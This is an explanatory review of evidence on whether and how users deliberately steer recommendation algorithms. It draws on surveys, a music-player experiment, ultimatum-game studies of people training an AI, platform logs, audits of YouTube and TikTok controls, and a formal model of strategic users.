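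Of the 20 who had interacted, 16 wanted to promote particular sources they liked or supported morally. One liked, shared, saved and commented on a video by a woman raising money on GoFundMe, to get it onto more people's feeds. The 20 who had held back gave more varied reasons. Eight wanted to stop the spread of content they considered harmful, including one who would not like or comment on a sensational news post for fear of boosting it. Seven mentioned politics, and two did not want others to know what they watched.

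The researchers call 32 "a surprisingly large group" but describe the results as preliminary and did not attempt a robust statistical analysis. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the population share could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 42 percent.

### The case that it is rare

Boutilier and colleagues at Google Research expect strategic behaviour by users to be "relatively limited", if it exists at all. They argue that people are unlikely to work out how such a complicated system will respond, and that those who do act strategically will often just be promoting a favourite artist or creator. They also expect people to put less effort into manipulation if they can tell the recommender their preferences and see why it recommends what it does. A user whose feed is already good also has little reason to manipulate it.

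The aims people reported in the Digital News Report fit this last argument. According to Nieman Lab, respondents in the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany who had tried to change what they saw mainly wanted their feeds to be more reliable, less toxic or more diverse in viewpoint, and cared less about making them more fun or interesting. They were responding to something they thought was wrong with their feeds, though they may also have favoured more respectable answers because the survey was about news.

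Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "strategic". Boutilier and colleagues reserve the word for actions that anticipate how other agents will act or react. A listener who believes the recommender is trying to serve them might play a track they don't much like in order to get better ones by the same artist. Boutilier and colleagues treat this as ordinary planning, while Cen and colleagues would call it strategic. Under the narrower definition, strategic users could be rare even if half of all users steer their recommendations.

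The strongest evidence for the sceptics is the volume of data each user produces. Narayanan's estimate of half a million videos over four years of TikTok use comes to about 2,400 a week. Someone who chose one response a week for its effect on the feed could truthfully answer "yes" in most of these surveys, yet all but about one in 2,400 of their responses would be naive. Two-thirds of users could therefore be steering their feeds while nearly all the data was still naive, as the platform assumes.

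But much deliberate steering uses likes, searches and "not interested" buttons, which are scarcer than watch time and can carry more weight in a ranking. If someone presses "like" only to train the feed, all their likes are strategic, even if they like few of the videos they watch. To determine how much steering affects the data, researchers would need to know what share of each kind of signal people choose for its effect. A survey that asks whether people have ever steered their feed doesn't measure that share.

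## Controlled experiments: whether behaviour changes with what people are told

Surveys rely on what people say about their own behaviour. Experimenters can check these accounts by giving similar people different descriptions of the same algorithm and comparing what they do. Strategic users should respond to the description they are given, while naive users should behave the same whichever one they see.

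It is hard to compare people who have been told different things about an algorithm on a real platform. If two groups hold different beliefs about the algorithm, they will send it different signals, and it will soon show them different content. Researchers then can't tell whether the beliefs or the content caused the difference in behaviour. Cen and colleagues avoided this problem by building a music player that chose songs at random, whatever the listener did.

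### The music player

The researchers recruited 750 people through CloudResearch Connect, an online panel, and analysed data from 657 after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or produced extreme results. Participants listened to popular songs from 16 genres in two five-minute sessions. They could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump to another point in it.

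At the start, half the participants read that the study was testing a music discovery algorithm that would learn their tastes and recommend songs for them to judge at the end. The other half read that the study aimed to learn what music the general population likes. In the formal model of a strategic user, someone who expects recommendations plans further ahead, because what they do now affects what they will hear later.

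In the first session, a warm-up, the researchers told everyone to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the second, they split the participants at random again, this time into three groups. The "likes" group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. The "listening time" group read that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. The uninformed group got the warm-up instructions again. The two descriptions of the purpose and three sets of instructions about the algorithm made six combinations.

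| Behaviour in the second session | "Likes" group compared with uninformed group | "Listening time" group compared with uninformed group | People expecting recommendations compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs liked or disliked | 2.9 more | 3.0 fewer | 3.6 more |
| Skips in a song's first five seconds | No significant difference | No significant difference | 3.0 more |
| Other clicks on the player (pause, restart, jump) | No significant difference | No significant difference | 6.9 more |
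| Average listening time per song | No significant difference | No significant difference | Roughly a fifth to a quarter shorter |
| Variation in listening time between songs | Lower, but not significantly (p = 0.06) | Higher, but not significantly (p = 0.06) | Lower |

The "likes" group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the "listening time" group 6.4, although both heard random songs from the same pool. The ratio of those averages is about 1.8, but the paper's abstract gives 1.9, which matches its regression estimate.

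The information led some people to start using the like and dislike buttons and others to stop. In the uninformed group, 15 percent liked or disliked at most one song, compared with 4 percent of the "likes" group and 23 percent of the "listening time" group. Expecting recommendations hardly changed the share of people who barely used the buttons, but it raised the share who liked or disliked more than 20 songs from 6 to 17 percent. The prospect of recommendations seems to have made active people more active without getting inactive people to start.

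Telling people that the algorithm tracked their listening time did not significantly change how long they listened on average. The researchers had expected this, since a strategic listener would stay longer with songs they wanted more of and leave the others sooner, and these changes could cancel out. Such behaviour should still make listening times more varied. The variation did increase, but the increase was just short of significance after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. The experiment gives good evidence that people adapt their explicit signals to what they believe about the algorithm, but only weak evidence that they adapt their implicit signals, which platforms mostly depend on.

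Cen and colleagues also expected people under 35 to be more strategic, but found no consistent difference. When participants expected recommendations, younger ones made 5.6 extra fast skips, compared with 1.3 among older ones, but older participants increased their likes and dislikes at least as much. Frequent users of music platforms did respond more strongly, adding 4.7 likes or dislikes compared with 1.5 among other participants, presumably because they care more about getting good recommendations.

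### Were people just trying to please the researchers?

Participants in an experiment may guess what the researchers hope to see and then do it, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. Someone who reads that an algorithm uses likes may press "like" because they think the researchers expect it. If that explains the results, they are weak evidence of how people behave on Spotify.

The people who expected recommendations behaved differently on every measure, even though the description they read of the study's purpose did not say which behaviour the algorithm would use. Each participant read only one of the two descriptions, so they could not compare them and work out that the researchers expected one group to press more buttons. This is Cen and colleagues' best reply to the objection that participants did what they thought the researchers wanted.

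This argument is reasonable, but the two descriptions differed in more than the promise of recommendations. One presented the session as a test of a music-discovery tool, and the other presented it as something like a poll of public taste. People who have agreed to help test a tool may click around more because they want to be diligent, without thinking much about the songs they will get at the end.

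The clearest effect of expecting recommendations was that people moved on from songs sooner. They therefore heard more songs in five minutes and had more chances to press "like" or "dislike", but they did not use these buttons significantly more per song than other people did. The differences between the "likes", "listening time" and uninformed groups remain large when counted per song.

Adjusting for behaviour in the warm-up session removes most of the effect of expecting recommendations. The differences in fast skips, other clicks and average listening time become indistinguishable from zero, while the difference in likes and dislikes shrinks but remains. The adjustment isn't a fair test, though, because participants had read about the recommendations before the warm-up. They may have changed their behaviour then and kept it up, in which case the adjustment would remove a genuine effect.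 Cen and colleagues leave it out of their main analysis for this reason. However, they did not measure behaviour before participants read about the recommendations, so they could not check whether the two groups already differed by chance. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference in likes and dislikes (p < 0.001), but it is harder to rule out for the other clicks (corrected p = 0.04).

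The researchers also point to changes in behaviour that the instructions never mentioned. CloudResearch's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms*, a short account of the study on the recruitment company's site, relies on this argument alone. The best example is the "listening time" group, who used the like and dislike buttons less although nobody had asked them to. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, but if an algorithm gives more weight to listening time, the buttons presumably matter less, and a participant trying to please the researchers could work that out as easily as one trying to influence the algorithm. The paper's other example from the information groups, the "likes" group's less varied listening times, is one of the results that fell short of significance.

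A further argument, that older and younger people adapted in different ways, is weak because people of different ages may have different ideas about how to be helpful. Random assignment does not rule this out, since it ensures only that age did not determine which description people read.

Cen and colleagues found no interaction between the two parts of the design, which is probably the most informative result. When told that likes count, people who thought they were helping to measure public taste adapted about as much as people who expected songs chosen for them. If people press "like" to improve their own recommendations, the second group should have adapted more.

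Cen and colleagues call this surprising. They suggest that people have learned on real platforms that likes matter, and fall back on those habits whatever the study's stated purpose. Participants may also have wanted their opinions to register. Someone answering a poll of public taste has a reason to use the buttons that count, even if they get nothing back. They would be cooperating with the researchers rather than steering. The estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter. The information could have had twice as much effect on people who expected recommendations as on those who didn't, without the study detecting it.

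All of these explanations undermine the exogeneity assumption. A sentence about how the algorithm worked changed how people responded to random songs from the same pool. A platform gives its users a similar hint when its help page lists likes among its main signals. The experiment provides stronger evidence that people adapt than it does about why.

### More signals, but not necessarily false ones

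The researchers did not ask participants what they thought of each song, so they had nothing to compare the likes with. They also counted likes and dislikes together, so the "likes" group may have pressed "like" more, "dislike" more or both. Every press may have been sincere. If so, a model trained on this group's data would have learned more about its members' tastes than one trained on the uninformed group's.

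A few people did send false signals. Besides the participant who gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, another was "not really crazy about" the band but hoped to push the algorithm towards rock. These comments come from the survey after the experiment and don't show how often participants did this. To measure misreporting, researchers would need to compare the signals with a second set of ratings that participants knew the algorithm would never use.

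Listening time gives better evidence that a model could go wrong. Among people who expected recommendations, 20 percent averaged less than ten seconds per song, compared with 11 percent of the others. Both groups heard random songs from the same pool, so they should have liked them about equally. But a model that treats listening time as a measure of enjoyment would estimate that the people expecting recommendations enjoyed the music less, even if no one was hiding anything. Cen and colleagues think these listeners were moving quickly through songs to give the algorithm more feedback, instead of taking time to enjoy the ones they liked.

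The same problem could affect the tests that platforms use to choose between algorithms. Cen and colleagues give the example of a new algorithm that gets more likes than the old one. Users might be pressing the like button more often because they enjoy the new algorithm's suggestions less and want to push it towards something better, but the platform would normally conclude that they prefer it.

### Teaching an AI to be fair

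Unlike in the music study, participants in a series of bargaining experiments at Washington University in St. Louis had to give up money to influence the algorithm. The experiments use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

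*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) asked participants to accept or reject 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half the offers came from an AI and half from other people. In the first experiment, 110 participants were told that their responses would train an AI that they would face in a later session, and 103 were told nothing about training. The participants who were training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $3 or less. The two groups did not differ on offers of $4 or more.

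Someone who expects to meet the AI again might reject an unfair offer now to get better ones later. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with three groups. One group would train an AI and face it later, another would train an AI that only other people would face, and a control group heard nothing about training. The two training groups rejected unfair offers at about the same rate, and more often than the control group. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes another version, with much the same results, in which participants learned that nobody in the study would face the AI.

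Participants gave up little money by rejecting offers. At the end of the 2023 experiments, the researchers picked one of the 24 rounds at random and paid each participant 5 percent of what they had earned in it, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents, and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so the effect might well shrink if the payments were larger.

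Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. People again changed their choices to train the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit. The researchers then invited them to play another time and told them that no AI would learn from their choices. Those who had trained the AI earlier kept behaving as they had during training, and the researchers concluded that they had formed a habit.

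If that is right, it supports Cen and colleagues' suggestion that people carry habits from real platforms into a laboratory. It also makes people's true preferences harder for a platform to discover. Even in a private mode that records nothing for personalization, users might keep skipping and liking as they had learned to do elsewhere. Habit is only one possible explanation, though. People may have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices, or playing the game may have changed what they thought was fair.

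The demand objection is at least as serious here as in the music study. In every round of the 2023 experiments, the training groups saw a webcam icon and a reminder that the offer would train AI, while the control group saw neither. People might reject unfair offers more often simply because they feel watched. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, WashU's account of the 2024 paper, Kool says the researchers had not asked about motives. He adds that the experiment may just have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

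Participants also didn't know how the AI would learn from them. It might have been learning to copy their idea of fairness or to find the lowest offer they would accept. Nobody measured which of these participants believed, though a strategic user's choices would depend on it.

A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), tested whether people were calculating their own advantage. It reversed the AI's role, so that the AI learned to respond to offers instead of making them. Some participants would later make offers to the AI they had trained. These participants still rejected unfair offers, although accepting them was the most profitable choice. Accepting would have earned them money at once and taught the AI to accept unfair offers from them in the next session.

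The researchers conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. But a person who had thought carefully and wanted the AI to stand up for fairness would have made the same choice, so the result is stronger evidence that people weren't acting out of greed than that they weren't deliberating. It still suggests caution in applying the formal model, because people seem to respond to the fact that a system is learning from them without necessarily working out which response would benefit them most over time.

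People may change what they do even when a system only predicts their behaviour. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants decided whether to give up a guaranteed reward and take only a box with unknown contents. In one experiment, some participants believed that an AI had set the contents by predicting their choice. Among them, 42 percent of those who had first exchanged messages with the AI gave up the guaranteed reward, as did 45 percent of those who had not. Substantially fewer people did so when a random draw set the contents. In a later set of scenarios, predictions by human experts shifted choices in the same direction. Participants in these experiments were not training a system, so some of the change in the bargaining experiments may come from people's feeling that a system is modelling their choices rather than from a wish to teach it.

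### Experiments on live feeds

Cen and colleagues call for experiments on real platforms, where people learn about the algorithm from experience rather than from instructions. Such an experiment would need to change what users believe about the algorithm while tracking what the feed shows them. Recent work on live feeds has tended to change the content rather than users' beliefs.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform that serves the average user about 400 videos a day. A campaign changed the ranking of at most one of those videos. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2 percent and night-time use by nearly 15 percent. Some of the effect on engagement lasted for several weeks.

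The paper argues that effects this large must involve more than a one-time change in content. One possibility is a feedback loop, in which users respond to the promoted video, the algorithm changes what it shows them next, and the initial effect grows. Users may also have changed how they responded to other videos. The experiment doesn't test whether beliefs affect behaviour, because the researchers varied what the feed contained and not what users knew about it. It does show why strategic users are hard to detect in a live feed, where a small intervention can greatly change the content.

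A field experiment in Kenya told people how an algorithm judged their behaviour, but that algorithm decided payments, not recommendations. *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, a trial registered for late May 2025, is closer to the music-player design. The plan is to give Douyin users different information and measure whether they turn personalization off and how long they spend on the app. The control group reads an irrelevant text of similar length, which is a better comparison than giving them nothing to read. But turning personalization off escapes the algorithm altogether, and the trial's main outcomes don't include likes, skips or searches. They would not show whether people who kept personalization on had started to choose those signals differently.

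## Logs and audits of live platforms: whether steering is visible and whether it works

A platform's logs are limited evidence of how common steering is, because they don't include users' reasons, and for most signals the reason is what distinguishes a strategic user from a naive one. Logs do cover far more people than any experiment, and they include clicks, likes and viewing times that nobody would remember in an interview. Most of the users they cover also don't know that someone is studying them, unlike participants in an experiment.

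### Why logs don't reveal intent

Suppose that cat lovers watch every cat video in their feeds unless they are holding back on purpose, and that everyone else watches 10 percent of them on average. A platform's log shows that users as a whole watch 40 percent, which could happen in at least two ways. Half of all users might love cats, with 30 percent of these cat lovers skipping every cat video on purpose so that their feeds don't fill up with them. The other cat lovers, who make up 35 percent of users, would watch every cat video, and the people who don't love cats would add 5 percentage points. Or only a third of users might love cats, with nobody holding back, since a third plus 10 percent of two-thirds is also 40 percent.

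In general, if L is the share of users who love cats and h is the share of cat lovers who hold back, then

watch rate = L(1 − h) + 0.1(1 − L).

Setting the watch rate to 0.4 leaves one equation with two unknowns. If h is 0, a third of users love cats. If h is 0.3, half do, and if h is 0.6, everyone does. A larger log would give a more precise watch rate but would not narrow this range. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

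Looking at users one at a time doesn't solve the problem. If 30 percent of cat lovers hold back from watching cat videos, their logs will look the same as those of people who dislike cats.

Researchers could tell the two populations apart by asking users whether they skip cat videos they would enjoy. They could also change what users believe about the algorithm, for example by telling a random sample that nothing they watch in the next week will affect their recommendations. If these users believe it and their feeds stay the same, the watch rate should rise to 55 percent if half of them love cats, because those who were holding back no longer have a reason to, but stay at 40 percent if only a third love cats and nobody was holding back. Cen and colleagues used a music player to test the effect of beliefs in a similar way, but on a live service only the platform could easily do so.

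Mozilla's *'Nothing changed'* reports a survey of 2,757 YouTube users, conducted between December 2021 and April 2022. When describing how they tried to control their recommendations, respondents mentioned avoiding or ignoring certain videos 224 times, including some videos they wanted to watch. One person avoided "guilty pleasure" content, and another skipped an appealing video for fear of getting politically extreme recommendations. In YouTube's log, each of these decisions would look like a lack of interest.

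Mozilla does not say how many of the 224 mentions involved videos that people wanted to watch. The respondents had also volunteered for a project called RegretsReporter, so they were probably less happy with YouTube than most users. The survey shows that people hold back, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of h.

Other tactics keep behaviour out of an account's history. Respondents mentioned private browsing 43 times and creating a separate account for certain videos 73 times. One interviewee would log out of YouTube to watch a Super Bowl commercial, then log back in.

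### What real users' records contain

Steering is easiest to see in signals that have little other use, though such signals are rare. People watch videos for many reasons, but they rarely press "Not interested" except to give the platform feedback.

*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of records from spring 2022 from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. About 29 percent of users had pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once. Even among these users, 60 percent had flagged fewer than one in every 1,000 videos they saw. They saw a median of 4,623 videos that month, so a rate below one in 1,000 means fewer than five flags for a typical user.

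These numbers are consistent with the surveys, which count any method of steering. But they suggest that platforms get very little of the most direct evidence of what people don't want. Kuaishou's buttons took several taps to reach, which may be part of the reason.

Watch time does not reliably identify unwanted videos. De Toni and colleagues found similar viewing patterns for flagged and unflagged videos, with users leaving many in each group almost immediately and watching others to the end. A model that treats a complete viewing as approval would therefore misread some of the videos people most want to avoid. Flagging did not always work either, since about 8 percent of these users came across a video they had already flagged.

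Researchers outside a platform can also use data donation, in which people request their own records from the platform and share them. Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, collected 9.2 million video views from 347 TikTok users, covering July 2020 to February 2022. The records also contained 1.1 million likes and about 13,000 searches, or roughly one like for every eight views and one search for every 700. Both signals are therefore much scarcer than watch time.

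Over their first 120 days in the data, participants spent more time on TikTok and liked more videos, but the share of videos they watched to the end stayed about the same. Zannettou and colleagues think this probably means that TikTok's algorithm prioritizes time on the app and likes over complete viewings. Alternatively, people may have gradually learned what likes do and begun to use them on purpose. The records fit both explanations, for the same reason that the cat-video log fits two different populations.

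Participants liked more videos from accounts they followed, but were more likely to finish videos from accounts they didn't follow. Zannettou and colleagues suggest that the videos from unfollowed accounts held attention better because they were more popular across TikTok. People may have liked more videos from followed accounts because they enjoyed them more or wanted to support the creators. Those likes were steering only if people hoped to see more of the creators' work.

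Donated records also have gaps. The fields that Zannettou and colleagues list in TikTok's export do not include "Not interested", so the clearest steering signal is missing. The export shows when each video started but not how long the person watched, so the researchers estimated viewing time from the intervals between videos. More than half the participants lived in Africa, although the researchers had advertised to people in the United States.

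One tactic from the interviews was following accounts to "seed" a feed. In the records, the average participant followed 40 accounts on the first day and about 350 after 120 days, yet the share of views from followed accounts stayed at about 10 percent. Following more accounts evidently did not give followed accounts a larger share of the feed, though it may have affected which topics TikTok chose for the rest.

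### Which signals change a feed

Whether steering works depends first on which signals the algorithm responds to. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and Zannettou (2024) studied these signals in real users' TikTok histories, dividing the videos into those that exploited a known interest and those that explored for new ones. According to Tubefilter (2024), a trade publication, 30 to 50 percent of the videos matched users' interests. Likes and follows mattered, but how much of a video people watched seemed to have little effect.

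That last finding is surprising, given how many TikTok users swipe quickly or replay videos to influence their feeds. It also conflicts with a 2022 audit by Boeker and Urman, which, as Kaplan and colleagues summarize it, found that follows and watch time had the greatest influence. Records from real users are weak evidence here because their signals are correlated. Someone who likes a cooking video has probably watched it and may also have searched for it or followed its creator, so it is hard to tell which action led to the next cooking video.

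A sock-puppet audit avoids this problem by using scripted accounts whose behaviour the researchers control. If two accounts differ only in that one likes cooking videos, and their feeds consistently differ, the likes are the likely cause. Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Interaction Equation*, ran such an audit on YouTube, Reddit and X in May and June 2024, with 80 accounts on each platform. Each account performed one type of action five times on one topic, then did the same for two more. The topics were the Kansas City Chiefs football team, elections and fitness.

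On YouTube, searching for a topic without opening any of the results had almost no effect on the home page. Searching and then viewing a video raised the topic's share of the home page by about 17 percentage points, and also pressing "like" brought the increase to 21 points. Subscribing to creators raised the share by only 4 points. On Reddit, joining communities added 22 points, far more than any other action. On X, no action added as much as 3 points on average.

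Habib and colleagues conclude that YouTube is especially sensitive to likes, but most of the effect they measured seems to come from viewing. The accounts that liked a video had also opened it, and the like added only about 4 points on average to the effect of opening it. It added 13 points for election videos and nothing for fitness videos.

Given the finding on searches, YouTube users in 2024 who searched for new topics to break up a repetitive feed probably had to watch some of the results as well. The finding does not rule out an effect from searches alone on TikTok or Douyin, where many users report one.

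Findings about particular signals can also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), a replication study, found that earlier results were hard to reproduce and held only for a short time. For example, after scripted accounts followed creators, a much smaller share of the videos they were shown matched their interests than Vombatkere and colleagues had reported. Accounts that gave explicit signals, such as likes, saw a wide range of topics at first, and strong personalization began only after about 1,000 videos. An audit that stopped after a few hundred videos could wrongly suggest that likes have very little effect.

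### Two tests of YouTube's controls

Platforms' tools for removing unwanted content should be the easiest way for users to steer recommendations. Two studies tested YouTube's tools in the early 2020s and reached very different conclusions about its "Not interested" button. Both are too old to describe YouTube's current algorithm, but their disagreement is still instructive.

In the larger study, *Meager and inadequate*, Mozilla gave 22,722 volunteers a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups that determined what the button did. Depending on the group, it pressed "Not interested", "Dislike" or "Don't recommend channel" on the volunteer's behalf, removed the video from their watch history, or, in the control group, sent nothing to YouTube. Research assistants then judged whether the videos in about 40,000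 pairs were too similar. Each pair consisted of a video that a volunteer had rejected and one that YouTube later recommended to them.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used scripted accounts instead of volunteers. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, opposition to religion, the political left or the political right. It then tried to get rid of the topic by repeating a single tactic 40 times. The table compares their results with the main figures from Mozilla's *Does this button work?*

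| YouTube control | Similar recommendations prevented, volunteers (Mozilla) | Average fall in the topic's share of the home page, scripted accounts (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43 percent | 49 percent |
| Remove from watch history | 29 percent | 77 percent |
| Dislike | 12 percent | 45 percent for videos already watched, 30 percent for recommended ones |
| Not interested | 11 percent | 88 percent |

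"Not interested" was the least effective control in Mozilla's study and the most effective in Liu and colleagues'. In Liu and colleagues' study, a script repeated the same routine 40 times in a few hours, pressing the button whenever the home page showed a video from a channel on its topic and doing nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever they disliked and otherwise used YouTube as usual, which may have included watching similar videos. A single press also doesn't show why the user rejected a video. Someone who rejects a Fox News clip may object to the presenter, the channel, the subject or political news in general.

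The studies also measured different outcomes. Liu and colleagues checked the top ten recommendations on the home page as soon as the script had finished. Mozilla tracked volunteers' recommendations for weeks and included those beside a playing video. In both studies the controls worked less well on recommendations beside a video, and Liu and colleagues found no significant effect there. They suggest that these recommendations depend more on the current video than on what the user did beforehand.

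The results are therefore compatible. Liu and colleagues showed what the button could do for someone who used it persistently against one topic, although each of their percentages comes from only five accounts per topic. Mozilla's figure is a better guide to ordinary use, in which the button had little effect.

Mozilla called the controls inadequate because even the best one prevented fewer than half of the unwanted recommendations. In the control group, about 2.3 percent of the pairs of rejected and recommended videos were too similar. A volunteer who had rejected only one video would seldom have seen anything like it again, even with a button that did nothing. Someone who had rejected dozens could still have come across unwanted videos regularly, because each new recommendation might resemble any of them.

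The low starting rate makes it hard for people to judge the controls from experience. In Mozilla's survey, 39 percent of those who had used YouTube's controls said their recommendations had not changed, while 28 percent said they had changed and 23 percent reported mixed results. The experiment found that every control had some effect. But hardly anyone would notice an 11 percent reduction in something already uncommon, so a person could easily conclude that a button did nothing.

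Some respondents also said that unwanted videos disappeared at first and later returned. The experiment provides little evidence that this is a general pattern. The controls were about as effective after four weeks as in the first week, and recommendations similar to the unwanted videos became rarer over time in every group, perhaps because interests fade from YouTube's model or because popular topics change.

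How often people use these controls depends partly on how easy they are to find. Volunteers with Mozilla's one-click button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own menus. The difference was not statistically significant because a few people gave huge amounts of feedback. When Mozilla left out anyone who had given more than 50 pieces, the figures were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. Liu and colleagues also surveyed US adults and estimated that 44 percent of YouTube users did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Someone with no negative feedback in a log may therefore be content with their recommendations or may never have opened the menu.

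### Pressing "Not Interested" on TikTok

The most detailed recent test of steering is the TikTok audit that Kaplan and colleagues at Northeastern University published in May 2026. (Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) mistakenly names Northwestern University.) They asked whether a user can get rid of a topic and whether it stays away. They ran the experiment five times for each of three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting), and every run had three phases of 200 videos.

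In the first phase, an account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in its For You feed, watching those on its topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. TikTok adapted quickly, and cooking videos made up 44.5 percent of the cooking account's feed, compared with 8.5 percent for an account that skipped everything.

For the second phase, the researchers copied the account's For You viewing history to several new accounts, so consistent differences between their feeds would come from what each account did next. Some accounts skipped every video. Others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". The button therefore had to outweigh a viewing, which TikTok would normally treat as a sign of interest, so it might work better for someone who presses it immediately.

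A separate test with cooking videos also included copied accounts that kept watching them. Cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for these accounts, 16 percent for accounts that skipped them and 4.75 percent for accounts that pressed "Not Interested". The 4.75 percent figure was not significantly different from that of accounts with no interest in cooking. This suggests that skipping removes about half of an unwanted topic and the button removes most of it.

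The results were less consistent across all 15 runs. The button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten runs, and there was no significant difference in the other five.

In the third phase, some accounts kept skipping videos or pressing the button, while others went back to watching videos on the topic in full. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when an account that had gone back to watching received significantly more videos on the topic than the matching account that had not.

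| Topic | Share of feed in the first phase (account that skipped everything) | "Not Interested" beat skipping | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5 percent (8.5 percent) | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 38 percent (1.5 percent) | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 44.5 percent (1.5 percent) | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

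With all topics combined, the rejected topic returned in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in five of 15 after "Not Interested". The button seems to have had both a larger immediate effect and a more lasting one, though with five runs per topic the differences between topics could be due to chance. In Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026), Levi Kaplan said that the button is generally better than swiping and that users should use it.

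A topic's return does not necessarily mean that the control has failed. Northeastern Global News says that unwanted topics may reappear within minutes of a user's last press of the button, but the accounts in the third phase also began watching the topic again when they stopped pressing. A person who does that may well want to see more of the topic, and a recommender should respond to the change. The experiment did not include accounts that stopped pressing the button and then skipped the topic, which would have shown how long the button's effect lasts by itself.

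For some users, though, the return would be a problem. Someone trying to give up sports betting might press "Not Interested" for weeks and then watch a few betting videos in a weak moment. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, pressing the button expresses the preferences of the reflective "system 2", while the viewing comes from the impulsive "system 1". The scripted accounts' behavior fits both this person and someone who has rediscovered an interest, and TikTok would also have trouble telling the two apart.

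The button's label is one basis for deciding which signal should count for more. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, argues that a platform has to make its buttons do what their labels describe. Otherwise, he says, the button is a "dark pattern", a design that misleads users, and violates the European Union's Digital Services Act. TikTok had not responded to Northeastern Global News when the article appeared. Sapiezynski's argument is stronger if users understand "Not Interested" as a lasting instruction rather than a comment on one video, but the audit doesn't address how they understand it.

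### From scripts to people

Kaplan and colleagues used scripted accounts, and they do not claim that real users would see effects of the same size. The scripts targeted one topic at a time and rejected it at every opportunity. Most people are less persistent, which should make steering harder for them. But people also have other interests, and watching something new can replace what they are trying to remove, whereas the scripts had no replacement. It is therefore hard to say whether the audit overstates or understates how well TikTok's controls work in everyday use.

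The researchers also point out that a statistically significant change may still disappoint users. In the cooking test, skipping cut the share of cooking videos by nearly half, but about one video in six was still about cooking. A user who had skipped every cooking video might reasonably feel that TikTok had ignored the skips, even though the change would count as a success in the audit.

How well steering works also depends on the topic. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) tracked how the feeds of 68 scripted accounts changed over 9 to 15 days, in September 2025 and January 2026. Each account liked, bookmarked and watched in full the videos that matched its interests. These signals produced strong personalization for cooking and US politics, but much less for vaccines and climate change, where TikTok tended to move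 accounts towards neutral content.

Pecher and colleagues welcome this as a safeguard on topics that attract misinformation. It also means TikTok may respond less to someone who wants more climate science videos than to a cooking enthusiast who does the same things. The climate science viewer could conclude that likes don't work, when the difference is in how TikTok treats the topic.

Kaplan and colleagues' results for sports betting may have a similar explanation. Betting videos returned less often than fitness videos, even though both were equally rare in the feeds of accounts that skipped everything, so scarcity alone is unlikely to explain the difference. TikTok has special rules for gambling content, but it also has rules for body-image content, which includes some fitness videos.

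Accounts focused on US politics gradually received more left-leaning videos, whereas several earlier audits had found that TikTok pushed users towards the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that US political events may have caused the shift. If so, a user trying to balance their feed during those months could have seen it change for reasons unrelated to their own signals.

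## Theory of one user and one model: what the model infers from strategic clicks

In a mathematical model, researchers decide what the user likes, so they can check whether the platform infers it correctly. An audit with scripted accounts can't show this because the accounts have no tastes of their own. Cen and colleagues used such a model in a 2023 paper and found that strategic clicks can improve a platform's current feed while misleading the platform about any other feed it might run.

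### The repeated game

The model is a game between one platform and one user. Before it starts, the platform commits to a finite set of user models, each of which gives the probability of every response to every item. It also commits to an algorithm that chooses items according to how likely the platform thinks each user model is. The user learns all this and picks a strategy, which is a rule for responding to each item. Then the rounds begin. The platform shows an item, the user responds, each collects a payoff, and the platform updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

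new probability of a user model ∝ old probability × probability that such a user would respond this way.

In this game, the strategic user predicts which user model the platform will eventually settle on and what feed will follow. If the platform could settle on more than one model, the user plans for the worst one. The effort of departing from naive behaviour may also reduce the user's utility.

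The game also describes a driver deciding which Uber rides to accept, or an employer choosing which candidates from a hiring platform to interview. It leaves out other users, whose behaviour also shapes a real feed.

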